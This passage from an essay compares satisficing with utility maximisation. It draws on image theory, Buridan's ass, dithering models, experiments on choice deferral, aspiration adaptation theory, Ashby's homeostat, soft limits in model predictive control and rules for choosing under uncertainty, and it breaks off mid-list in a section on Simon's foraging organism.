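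In three experiments reported in *Image Theory and the Appraisal of Employee Performance* (Dunegan, 2005), more than 400 participants read about a bookshop employee who had done various good and bad things. Their ratings of the employee's performance varied linearly with the number of good and bad behaviours. But when they decided about promotion, they at first followed the screening process that image theory describes. The same person may therefore weigh good against bad for one purpose and screen for another, which makes it hard to argue that people use a single procedure for every decision.

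Image theory resolves ties between acceptable options, but it is only partly a tolerance model. The person uses tolerances to screen the options, then compares those that pass with each other, which requires at least a partial ranking.

### The best within the limits

One participant in the LessWrong thread proposed a simpler form of such a mixture, in which a variable outside its tolerance prompts people to look for solutions, and they then choose among them by utility. In the participant's example, a craving brings a customer into an ice cream parlour, and the customer briefly compares price, taste and nutrition, then picks a flavour with a high utility, though not necessarily the highest.

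In the dinner example, this rule selects the leftovers for both scorers, including the one who would have ordered the takeaway without the limits. Scoring only the options within the limits reduces the harm a wrong weight can do, since the worst result is the less suitable of two acceptable dinners.

pjeby doubted that the customer computes any such score. On pjeby's account, people run through the flavours and notice what would go out of tolerance: this one costs too much, that one has nuts that cause indigestion. Some people do look for the best option, but then "have I found the best one yet?" is simply another perception that they check against a tolerance. The critic agreed that something like this sets the time limit, which for ice cream was about 90 seconds, after which an "overthinking" alarm goes off. But the alarm, the critic argued, governs only how long to think, and the thinking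 itself is still an attempt to maximise.

The critic seems right about this. A person can check whether they have found the best flavour only by comparing those seen so far, which requires some ranking of them. Describing the search as control of a perception explains why it starts and stops, but not why the person chooses pistachio.

pjeby's other objection is stronger. Asked how much money it would take to get them to eat garlic ice cream, the critic guessed $5 an ounce, then conceded that the true figure might be anywhere between paying 50 cents for it and demanding $30. Someone that unsure of their own rate of exchange may have a ranking for the occasion without having one utility function that covers all occasions. The leftovers and the sandwich don't require a rate of exchange, since one is better in every respect. A choice between a cheap dinner and a quick one would.

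### Picking without a reason

Often nothing favours one acceptable option over another. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser say that people *choose* when their preferences determine which option they take, and *pick* when they are indifferent and take one anyway. In a later essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of someone who wants a sweet and may take only one from a bowl of apparently identical sweets. The seventeenth-century philosopher Leibniz held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice must have some reason. Ullmann-Margalit accepts that this rules out choosing in her sense, but people still pick a sweet.

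Such situations are common even though few things are exactly alike. The philosopher Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, explains that this is because people often don't care about the differences or don't know about them. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*, calls picking easier and simpler than choosing, and thinks that government officials should sometimes do it. But picking need not be trivial, as Ullmann-Margalit noted. Somebody who has to open one of two identical doors, with a fortune behind one and nothing behind the other, can only pick.

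In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone (2011) argues that when reasons don't settle a choice, a causal process unrelated to reasons does, such as which sweet happens to be nearest the hand. He distinguishes picking in this way from tossing a coin, which is a formal lottery, and from following a hunch. He also argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. This is plausible for the sweets, since a person who wants a sweet can justify taking one without having to justify taking that one over its neighbour. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* (2012) similarly concludes that it is perfectly reasonable to take an option without a sufficient reason for preferring it.

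People who repeatedly face the same kind of tie may adopt a policy for it. Pettigrew's example is always taking the left-hand can of soup from the shelf. There can be a reason for the policy even when there is none for preferring that can, because the policy saves the person from hesitating each time. Other policies have more substantial reasons. When the evidence for and against a defendant is evenly balanced, a court acquits. A coin toss would also settle the case, but it could convict an innocent person as easily as free a guilty one, and most societies think convicting the innocent is worse. A household might similarly decide to eat whatever will spoil first, which would favour the leftovers.

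These policies can mislead anyone who infers preferences from behaviour. A shopper might adopt a policy of taking the left-hand can because they have no preference among the cans. After watching them do this a hundred times, an observer might wrongly conclude that they prefer the left-hand can, and give it a higher utility.

A tie between acceptable options also differs from the indifference in Ullmann-Margalit's example because a small improvement to one option doesn't break the tie. If someone tapes a penny to one of the sweets, most people will take that one. If only the limits matter, however, cutting the price of the sandwich from £3 to £2.99 changes nothing, because the sandwich already satisfied them. Philosophers find something similar in the "Hard Cases" discussed in *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025), where plenty of good reasons support each option but weighing them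 against one another doesn't settle the choice.

Few people are this indifferent about dinner. Someone who would rather keep their £3 has a preference that the £12 limit doesn't capture, and if they see both meals, they can choose the leftovers for that reason. Only an agent that doesn't care about cost below the limit has to pick without a reason.

### Can a tie last for ever?

In the old puzzle named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass stands midway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to go to either one. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Lamport (1984) found that a difficulty remains as long as the ass's choice depends on where it stands, even with a policy that seems to solve the puzzle, such as "always go left".

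One bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1, and the ass starts at some point *x* at or between them. Its position after *t* seconds is *Aₜ*(*x*). If it starts at a bale it stays there, so *Aₜ*(0) = 0 and *Aₜ*(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that the ass is a physical mechanism and that such mechanisms are continuous, which means that a tiny change in the starting point makes only a tiny change in the position at time *t*. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. So for any *t*, even one long enough for the ass to starve, there are starting points from which it has not reached either bale after *t* seconds.

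No mechanism can guarantee that it will make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a fixed time. It can guarantee that it will decide eventually, or that it will act by a deadline, but in that case the action may be halfway between the two options.

One proposed solution is to add a rule for indecision, such as having a driver stop at a railway crossing if they can't decide whether it is safe to cross. Lamport replies that the driver then has to decide whether they are undecided, which is also a discrete decision based on a continuous input. "Always go left" has the same weakness if the ass applies it only to ties, because it has to judge whether the bales are equally far away. Going left regardless of distance would avoid the problem, since it leaves nothing to decide, but few would recommend ignoring a much closer bale on the right.

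Lamport argues that random disturbances, another suggested way to tip the balance, would not guarantee that the ass avoids starving. Noise does make it impossible to starve the ass on purpose, just as small vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge. But if the ball starts at a random point, the vibrations are as likely to keep it on the edge as to push it off, so the ass might still starve by accident.

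The risk can be extremely small, however. If the ass starts at a random point and its distance from the midpoint doubles every second, the chance that it hasn't reached a bale after *t* seconds is 1 in 2ᵗ, or about one in a thousand after ten seconds and one in a million after twenty. Lamport describes the same exponential decline in well-designed electronic circuits that detect whether a signal arrived before or after a certain moment. A circuit that hasn't settled may put out 2.5 volts when 0 means "no" and 5 means "yes", and different parts of the computer may then read that voltage differently. Engineers therefore give the circuit a little more time, for example by letting the computer respond three instructions later, so that this failure becomes far less likely than other kinds.

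A driver at a railway crossing may not have the extra time to decide. Someone who could safely cross or safely wait might start, hesitate, and switch between the brake and the accelerator until the train arrives. Lamport leaves open whether such accidents happen. No experiment could confirm that a decision might take for ever, because an observer who gives up after a week cannot rule out a decision in the second week. In practice, observers can expect to see a few decisions take much longer than usual.

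A comment on the forum post *Buridan’s ass and the psychological origins of objective probability* usefully distinguishes Lamport's result from the problem of breaking a symmetry. An agent can break a symmetry by picking. Lamport's result applies whenever an agent has to choose between two acts based on a continuous quantity, so it favours neither theory of choice. A maximising agent has to decide which of two nearly equal scores is higher, and an agent with tolerance bands has to decide whether a variable almost exactly on a limit is inside or outside.

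### Hungry and thirsty at once

Indecision can also occur after an agent has started to act. An animal that is equally hungry and thirsty may eat a little, become more thirsty than hungry, walk to the water, drink a little, and walk back to the food. Biologists call this *dithering*. It differs slightly from the problem of the two dinners because both variables are outside their bands and the animal can correct only one at a time.

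A small model shows how much time an animal can lose by always attending to its larger need. The animal starts at a bush with a hunger of 20 units and a thirst of 20. A minute of eating or drinking removes one unit, and the pond is five minutes' walk away. The animal moves as soon as the other need becomes larger. It eats for one minute, which leaves hunger at 19 and thirst at 20, so it walks to the pond. After two minutes of drinking, thirst is down to 18, and the animal walks back. It continues with visits of two minutes until both needs are gone. By then it has spent 40 minutes eating and drinking and 100 minutes on 20 walks.

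The result is worse if the needs grow in the meantime. Suppose each grows by one unit every five minutes. A round trip with its two short visits takes 14 minutes, which adds 2.8 units to each need, but the visits remove only two. The animal gets hungrier and thirstier with each round trip.

The simplest remedy is for the animal to persist with one activity until the other need is larger by at least 10 units. In the earlier version, where the needs do not grow, it eats for 10 minutes, walks to the pond, drinks for 20, walks back and eats for another 10. This takes 50 minutes, including two walks. The gap between a household thermostat's two limits prevents constant switching in a similar way.

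Another remedy is mutual inhibition, in which the urge to do one thing weakens the urge to do the other. For instance:

urge to eat = hunger − 2 × urge to drink
urge to drink = thirst − 2 × urge to eat,

where neither urge can fall below zero. While the animal is eating and its urge to drink is zero, its urge to eat equals its hunger. The urge to drink then stays at zero until thirst is more than twice as large as hunger. Counting in whole minutes, the animal eats for 11 minutes, drinks for 16, eats for 8, drinks for 4 and eats for 1. The four walks bring the total to 60 minutes.

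The last two of those walks are to relieve a thirst of four units and a hunger of one. An animal whose tolerance band covered deficits of up to four units would not make them. A band can therefore also reduce dithering, but only near the end, when the needs are small.

At the start, with both needs at 20, the two equations also allow a state in which both urges equal 6⅔. This balance is unstable because if one urge becomes even slightly stronger, it weakens the other, which strengthens the first further. In an animal already standing beside the food, the urge to eat will normally have that slight advantage.

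Persistence also delays drinking. The dithering animal first drinks after six minutes, and the one with a margin of 10 units after 15. With a margin of 20, the animal would finish eating before going to the pond. This would save another walk and cut the total to 45 minutes, but the animal would not drink for the first 25, which is too long if its thirst is close to the limit of what it can survive. A suitable margin therefore depends on the distance between food and water and on how fast each need becomes dangerous.

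### What the sandwich costs

The person who settles for the sandwich when there are leftovers in the fridge loses £3, five minutes and a unit of fullness. If this happens weekly, the loss is £156 and more than four hours a year. A defender of tolerance rules has to explain why anyone should accept it.

The usual defence of stopping at an acceptable option is that looking for something better takes time and effort. This defence suits the house sale, because the seller who accepts $16,000 on Monday does not know that $25,000 will come on Tuesday, and waiting might bring nothing. Simon conceded that if the costs of search and the payoffs could both be measured in money, one could calculate how long a person should keep searching, but he argued that people generally do not know these costs. Whether stopping at an acceptable option counts as maximising once the cost of search is included is a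 separate question about utility functions.

The defence is much weaker when the person has already seen both dinners. They don't need to search further, and because the leftovers are better in every respect, they don't need to weigh one attribute against another. A rule that still treats the two dinners as equal gives up an improvement that would take no extra effort to get. Simon's seller avoids this by accepting the highest of the offers that arrive on one day. The same policy would work for dinner if the person stopped looking once something was acceptable but compared the options already found.

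This policy clearly favours one option only when that option is at least as good as the others in every respect. If the sandwich were free and the leftovers cost £3, the person would have to decide whether an extra unit of fullness and five minutes saved were worth the money. They might reasonably prefer to eat whichever was nearer rather than work it out.

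## Choosing when no option is acceptable

If the leftovers and bread are gone, the person choosing a dinner can cook a meal, which takes 11 per cent longer than their time limit, or order the takeaway, which costs 25 per cent more than their money limit. Skipping dinner would also break a limit, because it would leave their fullness below 5. Perplexed's second question in the LessWrong thread was what an agent does in a no-win choice like this.

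### Putting off the choice

pjeby's answer was "We waffle, or try to avoid making the decision in the first place." The example was how people typically react to trolley problems, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

Waiting sometimes helps, since a housemate may come home with more bread. But the tram keeps moving while the bystander hesitates, and the hungry person gets hungrier. If every variable would stay within its limits during the wait, waiting would be an acceptable option, so the person would not face a no-win choice.

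The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested whether people put off a choice more often when the options are hard to compare (*Choice under Conflict*, 1992). In one experiment, described in *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993), participants looked through a list of 12 bets and were then offered two of them. They could take one, or pay $1 to add a third, drawn at random from the list. Some participants were offered a 65 per cent chance of $15 and a 30 per cent chance of $35. For others, the second bet was a 65 per cent chance of $14, plainly worse than the first. A parallel experiment used student flats with different rents and distances from campus. On average, participants asked for another option 64 per cent of the time when the two were hard to compare, and 40 per cent when one was plainly better.

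Someone who maximises utility should not behave like this. The 65 per cent chance of $15 was on offer in both comparisons, so the best bet in the hard comparison was at least as good as the best bet in the easy one, and there was no more to gain from adding a third bet to the hard comparison than to the easy one.

In another experiment, students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players. They could buy one or wait until they learnt more about the models. Three groups, of 121, 124 and 62 students, saw different offers.

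| On offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony at $99, top-of-the-range Aiwa at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

A student who would rather buy the Sony than wait has no obvious reason to change her mind when the shop also sells a good Aiwa. She might, however, take the second bargain as a sign that there are more elsewhere. To rule out this explanation, Tversky and Shafir offered 80 students a real exchange, with no option of waiting. The students had earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire, and could swap the money for a prize worth a little over $2. When the only prize was a metal pen, 75 per cent took it. When they could choose the metal pen or two plastic pens, only 47 per cent took a prize.

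A simple tolerance rule does not easily explain these results either. Most students would have bought the Sony if it had been the only player on offer, so it was presumably acceptable. An agent that takes the first acceptable option would therefore have bought one of the two players. A defender of the rule could borrow Simon's suggestion that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find. A second good offer would then make the first less satisfactory, but an inferior Aiwa would not.

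But the effect may not be real. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) re-examined the published data and ran 40 replications, some exact and some with altered designs, with 26,703 participants in total. The results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings can be repeated. Simonson had co-written the 1993 review, so he had no obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. For now, the percentages above describe the original experiments but are weak evidence about people in general.

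The CD players and pens were also attractive, unlike the options in a no-win choice. The closest evidence comes from five studies in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*. Time pressure made people less likely to put off choosing when each option had its own good feature, but not when each had its own bad feature. The cooked meal and the takeaway are more like the second pair. Dhar (1997) found that after people had practised making trade-offs in money, the difference in attractiveness between options had less effect on whether they put off choosing. This is what one would expect if people delay because they have no rate of exchange. Both findings come from the line of research that the replications have called into question.

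Whether people put off a decision may depend more on its importance than on the conflict between the options. In seven experiments, *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* found that people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when the delay cost them money and brought no material benefit. This did not depend on how much the options conflicted, though importance made no difference when one option was clearly the best. People may hesitate over trolley problems mainly because lives are at stake, and if so, they would hesitate much less over what to have for dinner.

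Hesitating over dinner makes the options worse. After 20 minutes of indecision, the takeaway would arrive 50 minutes after the person came home. It would then break both limits, and the cooked meal would be 25 minutes late.

### Two thermostats in one office

An agent made of feedback loops may show no outward hesitation, because each loop responds to its own deviation with no decision needed. If two loops control the same variable but have different reference values, they work against each other.

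Suppose an office has two units that can both heat and cool. One thermostat has a set point of 18 °C and the other of 22. Each unit has a gain of *G*, and *d* is again the temperature the room would have without them. Then

*p* = *G*(18 − *p*) + *G*(22 − *p*) + *d*,

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* = (40*G* + *d*)/(1 + 2*G*).

With a gain of 99 and *d* at zero, the room settles at 3960/199, or about 19.9 °C. The first unit's output is 99 × (18 − 19.9), or about −188 degrees, so it is cooling the room, while the second unit's output is about +208. Together they do almost 400 degrees' worth of heating and cooling to warm the room by 20. Alone, the second unit would hold the room at 21.8 °C with an output of 21.8.

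The signs of conflict are the electricity bill and a steady temperature that matches neither set point. Someone who looked only at the thermometer might think the system was working very well, because the room warms by only a twentieth of a degree when the weather turns ten degrees warmer. Raising the gain normally improves control, but here it increases the waste. At the lower gain of 9, the outputs are only about −8.5 and +27.5.

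No real unit can produce 200 degrees of heating. If each can produce at most 50 degrees of heating or cooling, then whenever the room would be between about 18.5 and 21.5 °C without them, both run at full power and cancel out, so the temperature follows the weather. Together they therefore fail to control the room between the two set points, though either could have done so alone.

In Powers's hierarchy, such a conflict can arise when two higher loops send different references to the same lower one. An employee may want to stop a bad plan, which requires frank criticism, but also to keep the manager's goodwill, which requires very little criticism. The employee may then make a few lukewarm remarks that achieve neither aim, and feel a great deal of strain. Supporters of the theory explain much psychological distress this way, which is a far larger claim than can be established from the equations.

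Tolerance bands prevent the conflict between the two units if the bands overlap. With bands of 17 to 20 °C and 19 to 23 °C, both units switch off when the room is between 19 and 20 °C. With bands of 17 to 19 °C and 21 to 23 °C, no temperature is within both bands, so the office has a no-win choice that no one has noticed.

### Looking further or lowering the standard

Simon proposed two things an agent can do when no option is acceptable. One is to look for options it has not yet considered. If the £15 for the takeaway includes £3 for delivery, the person could walk over and collect the food instead. If that takes ten minutes longer than delivery, dinner would cost £12 and take 40 minutes, both within the limits.

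Simon gave a number of students and friends a problem about running a hot-dog stand, in which the payoff depended heavily on a very uncertain event. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options in the problem. They disliked one that would bring either a very large profit or ruin, and tried to invent others whose results depended less on the event. Simon offered this as a casual observation, but people often respond similarly when a friend gives them a trolley problem.

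The other way is to lower the aspiration level. Simon suggested, as a "vague principle", that the level falls when a person has trouble finding satisfactory options. A house seller might start with a high acceptance price, watch what buyers offer, and gradually lower it until a buyer meets it. He thought that organisms would differ in how much they relied on each method, and that the more persistent ones would search more and lower their standards less.

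A seller who considers only price knows which standard to lower, but someone choosing dinner could accept a higher cost or a longer wait, and Simon's principle doesn't specify which. The German economist Reinhard Selten worked on this problem from 1962, when he and Heinz Sauermann published their *aspiration adaptation theory*. In a lecture on the theory, Selten explained that people in it pursue several goals and have no utility function. They have an aspiration level for each goal and check whether they can reach all the levels together. If they can, they take the most urgent goal whose level can still be raised and raise it by one step. If they can't, they lower the level of one particular goal, called the *retreat variable*, by one step.

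Someone whose retreat variable is money, and who moves in steps of £1, raises the cost limit from £12 to £15 in three steps, and the takeaway becomes acceptable. Someone whose retreat variable is time, and who moves in steps of five minutes, needs only one step to make the cooked meal acceptable. Both need to know whether they would give up time or money first, but neither needs an exact exchange rate between the two.

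In *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, Selten (2008) tested the theory by having participants run a simulated monopoly for profit over 50 periods. They could use a planning tool to check whether a set of aspiration levels was feasible. They mostly changed their levels as the theory predicts, and in many cases the levels almost stopped changing. Participants who reached this stage tended to earn more, though some departed from the theory to find more profitable levels at which to settle. The planning tool weakens this evidence, because it encourages people to think in aspiration levels. More successful participants also tended to keep the same goals, but people whose plans are working have less reason to change them.

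The participant in the LessWrong thread who had proposed combining tolerances with utilities suggested that stress adjusts the tolerances. Someone who craves ice cream in the desert is unhappy for a while, then puts up with a lack of ice cream that would have been intolerable before. Back in civilisation, they have less tolerance for trips to the desert. This adds to Simon's account the idea that experiencing a no-win choice makes a person more careful to avoid another.

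Lowering a standard can turn into a habit. Suppose Huxley College lowers the bottom of its acceptable range by two points whenever entrance scores are about to fall below it, and scores fall by two points a year. After ten years scores are 20 points lower, and the director has never had a reason to start a recruitment drive. Each adjustment was reasonable if compared only with the year before. A college could guard against this by lowering the limit for one year only. Some limits cannot be moved at all, such as the lowest blood sugar level a person can survive.

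### Ashby's homeostat

An animal in danger may not know which of its possible actions would help. Ashby wanted to explain how it could still find the right one, using only means that a machine could also have. In the late 1940s he built such a machine, the homeostat, which *Design for a Brain* describes in detail.

The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on top that can turn to either side of a central position. The angles of the magnets are the variables that have to stay within limits. Each unit sends the other three an electric current proportional to its magnet's angle, and this current turns their magnets. A rotary switch on each unit determines how strongly the incoming currents act and in which direction. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together have 25⁴ = 390,625 possible settings. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers.

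With some settings the machine is stable. If someone pushes a magnet aside, the currents bring all four back to the centre. With other settings the push sets off currents that turn the magnets further away. When a magnet has turned about 45 degrees, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position. The switch keeps moving, one position every two or three seconds, as long as the magnet stays beyond that limit. Once a setting brings the magnet back, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is.

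Ashby called a system of this kind *ultrastable*. It changes its setting only when the current one drives a magnet past its limit, so a good setting lasts even though the system has no mechanism for recognising it.

In one demonstration with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The first new switch position corrected this. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. He compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round would make every roll worse until the aircraft crashed. A homeostat would make the roll worse only until its switch moved to a suitable position, so the aircraft would recover if it had enough height.

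The machine also adapted to changes that Ashby had not planned when he built it. He joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, which made the system unstable. The switches moved until the system was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because the new setting had depended on the fibre.

Ashby saw the same process in animals. He cites an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who put a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit the floor until it happened to press the pedal. After about ten trials it went straight to the pedal. Ashby also cites *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When the biologist H. S. Jennings released coloured particles into the water around one, it bent to the side, then briefly reversed the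 current that carries food to its mouth, then withdrew into its tube, and finally left the tube and swam away. *Stentor* is less like the homeostat than Ashby suggests, because its reactions usually came in the same order, from the least disruptive to abandoning its tube, whereas the homeostat's settings are not ordered from mild to drastic.

### Why random search slows down

How long the search takes depends on the share of settings that work. If one in ten works, a machine that tries settings at random will need ten attempts on average, whether it has a thousand settings or a billion. But this share usually shrinks quickly as the system grows, so larger systems tend to take longer to search.

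Ashby calculated how quickly the search time grows when one setting has to suit several environments. If one setting in ten is stable in any given environment, and the machine tries ten settings a second, it adapts to one environment in a second on average. Only one setting in a thousand suits three environments, so finding one takes 100 seconds on average. Finding one that suits 20 environments would take 3.2 billion centuries.

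In another of Ashby's examples, a system has a thousand variables, and each has a one-in-two chance of becoming stable in any second. If they must all become stable in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If each can stay stable while the next searches, the average is 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. (Ashby's book gives eight minutes, an arithmetic slip.) If they all search at the same time without disturbing each other, even the slowest will usually finish in about 11 seconds.

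So an agent can use random search only if it can divide its problem into parts and keep the parts it has already solved. Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, confirmed the general pattern in a simulated robot. Adding units made the homeostat slower to reach equilibrium, and removing connections between them made it faster. The homeostat does not keep earlier solutions, so if it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to start again when it returns to the first, whereas a child can learn two times three without forgetting two times two.

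Trial and error also requires a warning before the damage is done. The homeostat cannot avoid a state that suddenly releases a powerful spring and drags its magnets away from the centre, because nothing happens beforehand to move the switches. Ashby pointed out that animals have the same weakness, which is why traps and tasteless poisons work on them. He also cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother several times smelt burning and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. An agent must also time its attempts well, because it may abandon something that was about to work if it changes its behaviour too soon, and may suffer serious harm if it waits too long.

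### Powers's reorganisation

Powers's account of learning, which he called *reorganisation*, resembles Ashby's. When an organism's essential variables stay away from their reference values, the control hierarchy starts to change at random. For example, a loop may acquire a different gain or connect to a different loop below it. The changes come faster when the deviation is large and stop when it is gone.

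In later versions of the theory, the changes follow a method that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to find food. The bacterium cannot steer, so it swims in a roughly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It swims for longer before tumbling if conditions are improving, so on average it moves towards the food. Reorganisation works the same way if a loop's settings keep changing in one direction while the deviation shrinks, and take a new random direction when it grows.

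This method can be much faster than the homeostat's because it builds on partial reductions in the deviation, whereas the homeostat discards settings that almost work along with hopeless ones. But the faster method needs small changes in the settings to have small effects on the deviation. If only one exact combination works and all the others are equally bad, the deviation doesn't show which way to change the settings.

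Reorganisation could also end a conflict between loops. If the references of the two office thermostats drifted at random, and kept drifting in any direction that reduced the wasted heating and cooling, they would eventually converge. For the employee, the change would have to happen in the higher loops, perhaps by making the manager's goodwill matter less. But random changes can also spoil loops that were working. The idea is also hard to test in people, because almost any gradual improvement with a few setbacks would fit it.

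### Choosing the smallest violation

Most people in the kitchen would not do any of these things for long before asking which dinner is less bad. They could compare the overruns as percentages. The cooked meal exceeds the time limit by 11 per cent and the takeaway exceeds the budget by 25 per cent, so they would cook. They could also rank the limits. If time ranks above money, they would order the takeaway because it has no time overrun, and the extra £3 would not affect the choice.

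Control engineers use both methods because sometimes no plan can keep a system within its limits. In *model predictive control*, a computer predicts how the system will behave over the next few minutes or hours. It finds the series of actions that keeps every variable within its limits while minimising a quantity such as energy use, carries out the first action, measures the result and starts again. If someone has left a window open and the room is at 16 °C, the heater may be unable to bring it up to the 18 °C minimum in the next few minutes. The calculation then has no solution, so the heater receives no instruction even though the room is too cold.

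The usual remedy is to make some of the limits *soft*. The engineer relaxes the minimum temperature from 18 to 18 − *s*, where *s* is zero or more, and adds a penalty for *s* to the cost of the plan. There is then always a plan that meets the limits. Limits that nobody can exceed, such as the heater's maximum output, remain hard.

The form of the penalty affects what the controller does even when it could satisfy every limit. Suppose each degree below 18 saves £1 of energy. With a penalty of £10 per degree, falling below the limit always costs more than it saves, so the controller does it only when it has to. With a penalty of £10 × *s*², where *s* is the number of degrees below 18, the penalty for a small violation is less than the saving. The net cost, 10*s*² − *s*, is lowest when *s* is 0.05, so the controller will keep the room a twentieth of a degree too cold to save money.

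With soft limits, the two dinners are easy to compare. Suppose each minute over the limit carries a penalty of 1 point and each pound over carries a penalty of *w* points. The cooked meal then has a penalty of 5 and the takeaway 3*w*, so the person should cook if *w* is more than 1⅔. The rule about percentages also implies a value for *w*. One minute is 1/45 of the time limit and one pound is 1/12 of the money limit, so the rule treats a pound as equal to 45/12, or 3.75, minutes, although the person never chose this rate of exchange.

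Ranked limits do not need a rate of exchange. The controller first minimises the violation of the most important limit, then holds that violation fixed while it minimises the violation of the next limit, and so on down the list. In a chemical plant, the pressure in a tank might rank above the purity of the product, since no improvement in purity is worth an explosion. Ranking works less well for dinner, because someone who ranks time above money would order the takeaway even if it cost £150 and the cooked meal took 46 minutes. They could decide to overlook a minute or two, but that would only move the time limit.

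Either way, the person has to compare variables with each other, which tolerance limits had seemed to make unnecessary. If Simon was right that people lack the weights for this, they will still lack them when no option is acceptable. But the limits still restrict the comparison to the amounts by which each option exceeds them. The person has to decide whether going five minutes over the time limit is worse than going £3 over the price limit, but not what every minute and every pound is worth.

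Percentages are a problem because they depend on how a person expresses a limit. Someone who allows £12 an evening for dinner could instead allow £84 a week. The extra £3 would then be less than 4 per cent of the limit instead of 25, and the person would choose the takeaway. Similarly, a room at 24 °C is 9 per cent above a limit of 22 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same room is at 75.2 degrees against a limit of 71.6, an excess of only 5 per cent.

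For essential variables, a better measure is how much of the margin between the limit for action and serious harm the agent has used up. With Ashby's two limits for blood sugar, 0.07 and 0.06 per cent, a reading of 0.065 means that half the margin is gone. An animal with several such deviations could attend first to the one closest to serious harm. If even the smallest violation would be fatal, it may do better to gamble on an option that could avoid one. Five minutes and £3 are nowhere near serious harm, so to compare them the person would have to think about what each would make them miss that evening, such as the start of a film or a drink with a friend.

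## Choosing when outcomes are uncertain or delayed

People rarely know the results of their options as exactly as the person comparing dinners did. A delivery may arrive late, and the worst effects of smoking come decades after the first cigarette. Expected utility theory can handle both problems because it weights every possible outcome by its probability, whenever the outcome occurs. A thermostat, by contrast, uses no probabilities and responds only to the present temperature.

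In another LessWrong discussion, about control theory, a commenter objected that a utility function can rank two policies that might each create many new lives but might also kill some people, with different numbers and odds, whereas it is unclear how a controller would choose between them. Another participant replied that a designer would have to add both probabilities and foresight to the controller. It could, for example, take the whole probability distribution of outcomes as its input and act when that differs from a target distribution. But to compare two distributions, it would need a formula that scores how close each is to the target, and the participant conceded that this formula would be a utility function under another name.

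There are simpler ways to add probabilities to a tolerance band, and they lead to different choices from one another.

### Three rules for gambles

Someone is booking a cottage for a winter weekend and wants the living room to be between 18 and 22 °C. All three cottages on offer have unreliable heating that guests cannot adjust.

| Cottage | Possible temperatures | Average | Chance of 18 to 22 °C |
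|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 10 or 30 °C, equally likely | 20 °C | 0% |
| Forge | 20 °C (80%) or 5 °C (20%) | 17 °C | 80% |
| Lodge | 19 °C (90%) or 25 °C (10%) | 19.6 °C | 90% |

pjeby's wording was that people keep the *expected value* of a variable within tolerance. If *X* is the temperature and the band runs from *L* to *U*, an option is then acceptable when

*L* ≤ E(*X*) ≤ *U*.

By this rule the Mill is acceptable, because its average temperature is exactly 20 °C, even though the guest is certain to be freezing or sweltering. The Forge is unacceptable, even though the guest would be comfortable there four times out of five.

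A guest could instead choose the option with the highest probability of staying in the band, P(*L* ≤ *X* ≤ *U*). Here, that option is the Lodge. This best-chance rule gives the same choices as maximising expected utility with a utility of 1 inside the band and 0 outside.

Or the guest could accept anything whose probability of staying in the band is high enough:

P(*L* ≤ *X* ≤ *U*) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk of failure that the guest will put up with. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, describe a learning algorithm by Reverdy and colleagues that works this way. It stops exploring once the option it has chosen meets the required level with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ at 25 per cent, the Forge and the Lodge are both acceptable and the guest faces a tie. With δ at 5 per cent, neither is, and the guest faces a no-win choice. Setting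 δ to zero gives Simon's 1955 requirement that every possible outcome be satisfactory. The threshold rule can also violate the independence axiom, unlike the best-chance rule.

The expected-value rule makes sense when outcomes accumulate. Equal numbers of buckets of water at 10 and 30 °C make a bath at about 20 °C, and someone with a monthly food budget can balance an expensive week with a cheap one. pjeby may have had such cases in mind. But the guest spends the weekend in one room at one temperature, so a comfortable average over the possible temperatures doesn't help if the room turns out to be cold.

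Neither probability rule distinguishes a slight failure from a severe one, so a room at 17.9 °C and a room at 5 °C both simply count as failures. With several variables, the overall risk also depends on whether they fail together. If a dinner has a 90 per cent chance of staying within the cost limit and the same chance of staying within the time limit, the chance that it meets both is anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent, depending on how often the expensive dinners are also the slow ones. An agent that checks each variable separately can therefore accept more risk than it meant to.

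### Simon's foraging organism

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how little an organism needs to survive when it cannot know where it will next find food.

His organism wanders through a maze of branching paths. A few of the branching points have food, scattered at random. The organism can see a short way ahead, and when it sees food it goes straight there and eats. If it sees none, it takes any path and looks again. It can store enough energy for a limited number of moves, and when it isn't hungry it rests. Four numbers determine its chance of reaching the next meal:

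- *p*, the share of branching points that have food;
- *d*, the number of paths leading on from each point;
- *v*, the number of moves ahead that the organism can see;
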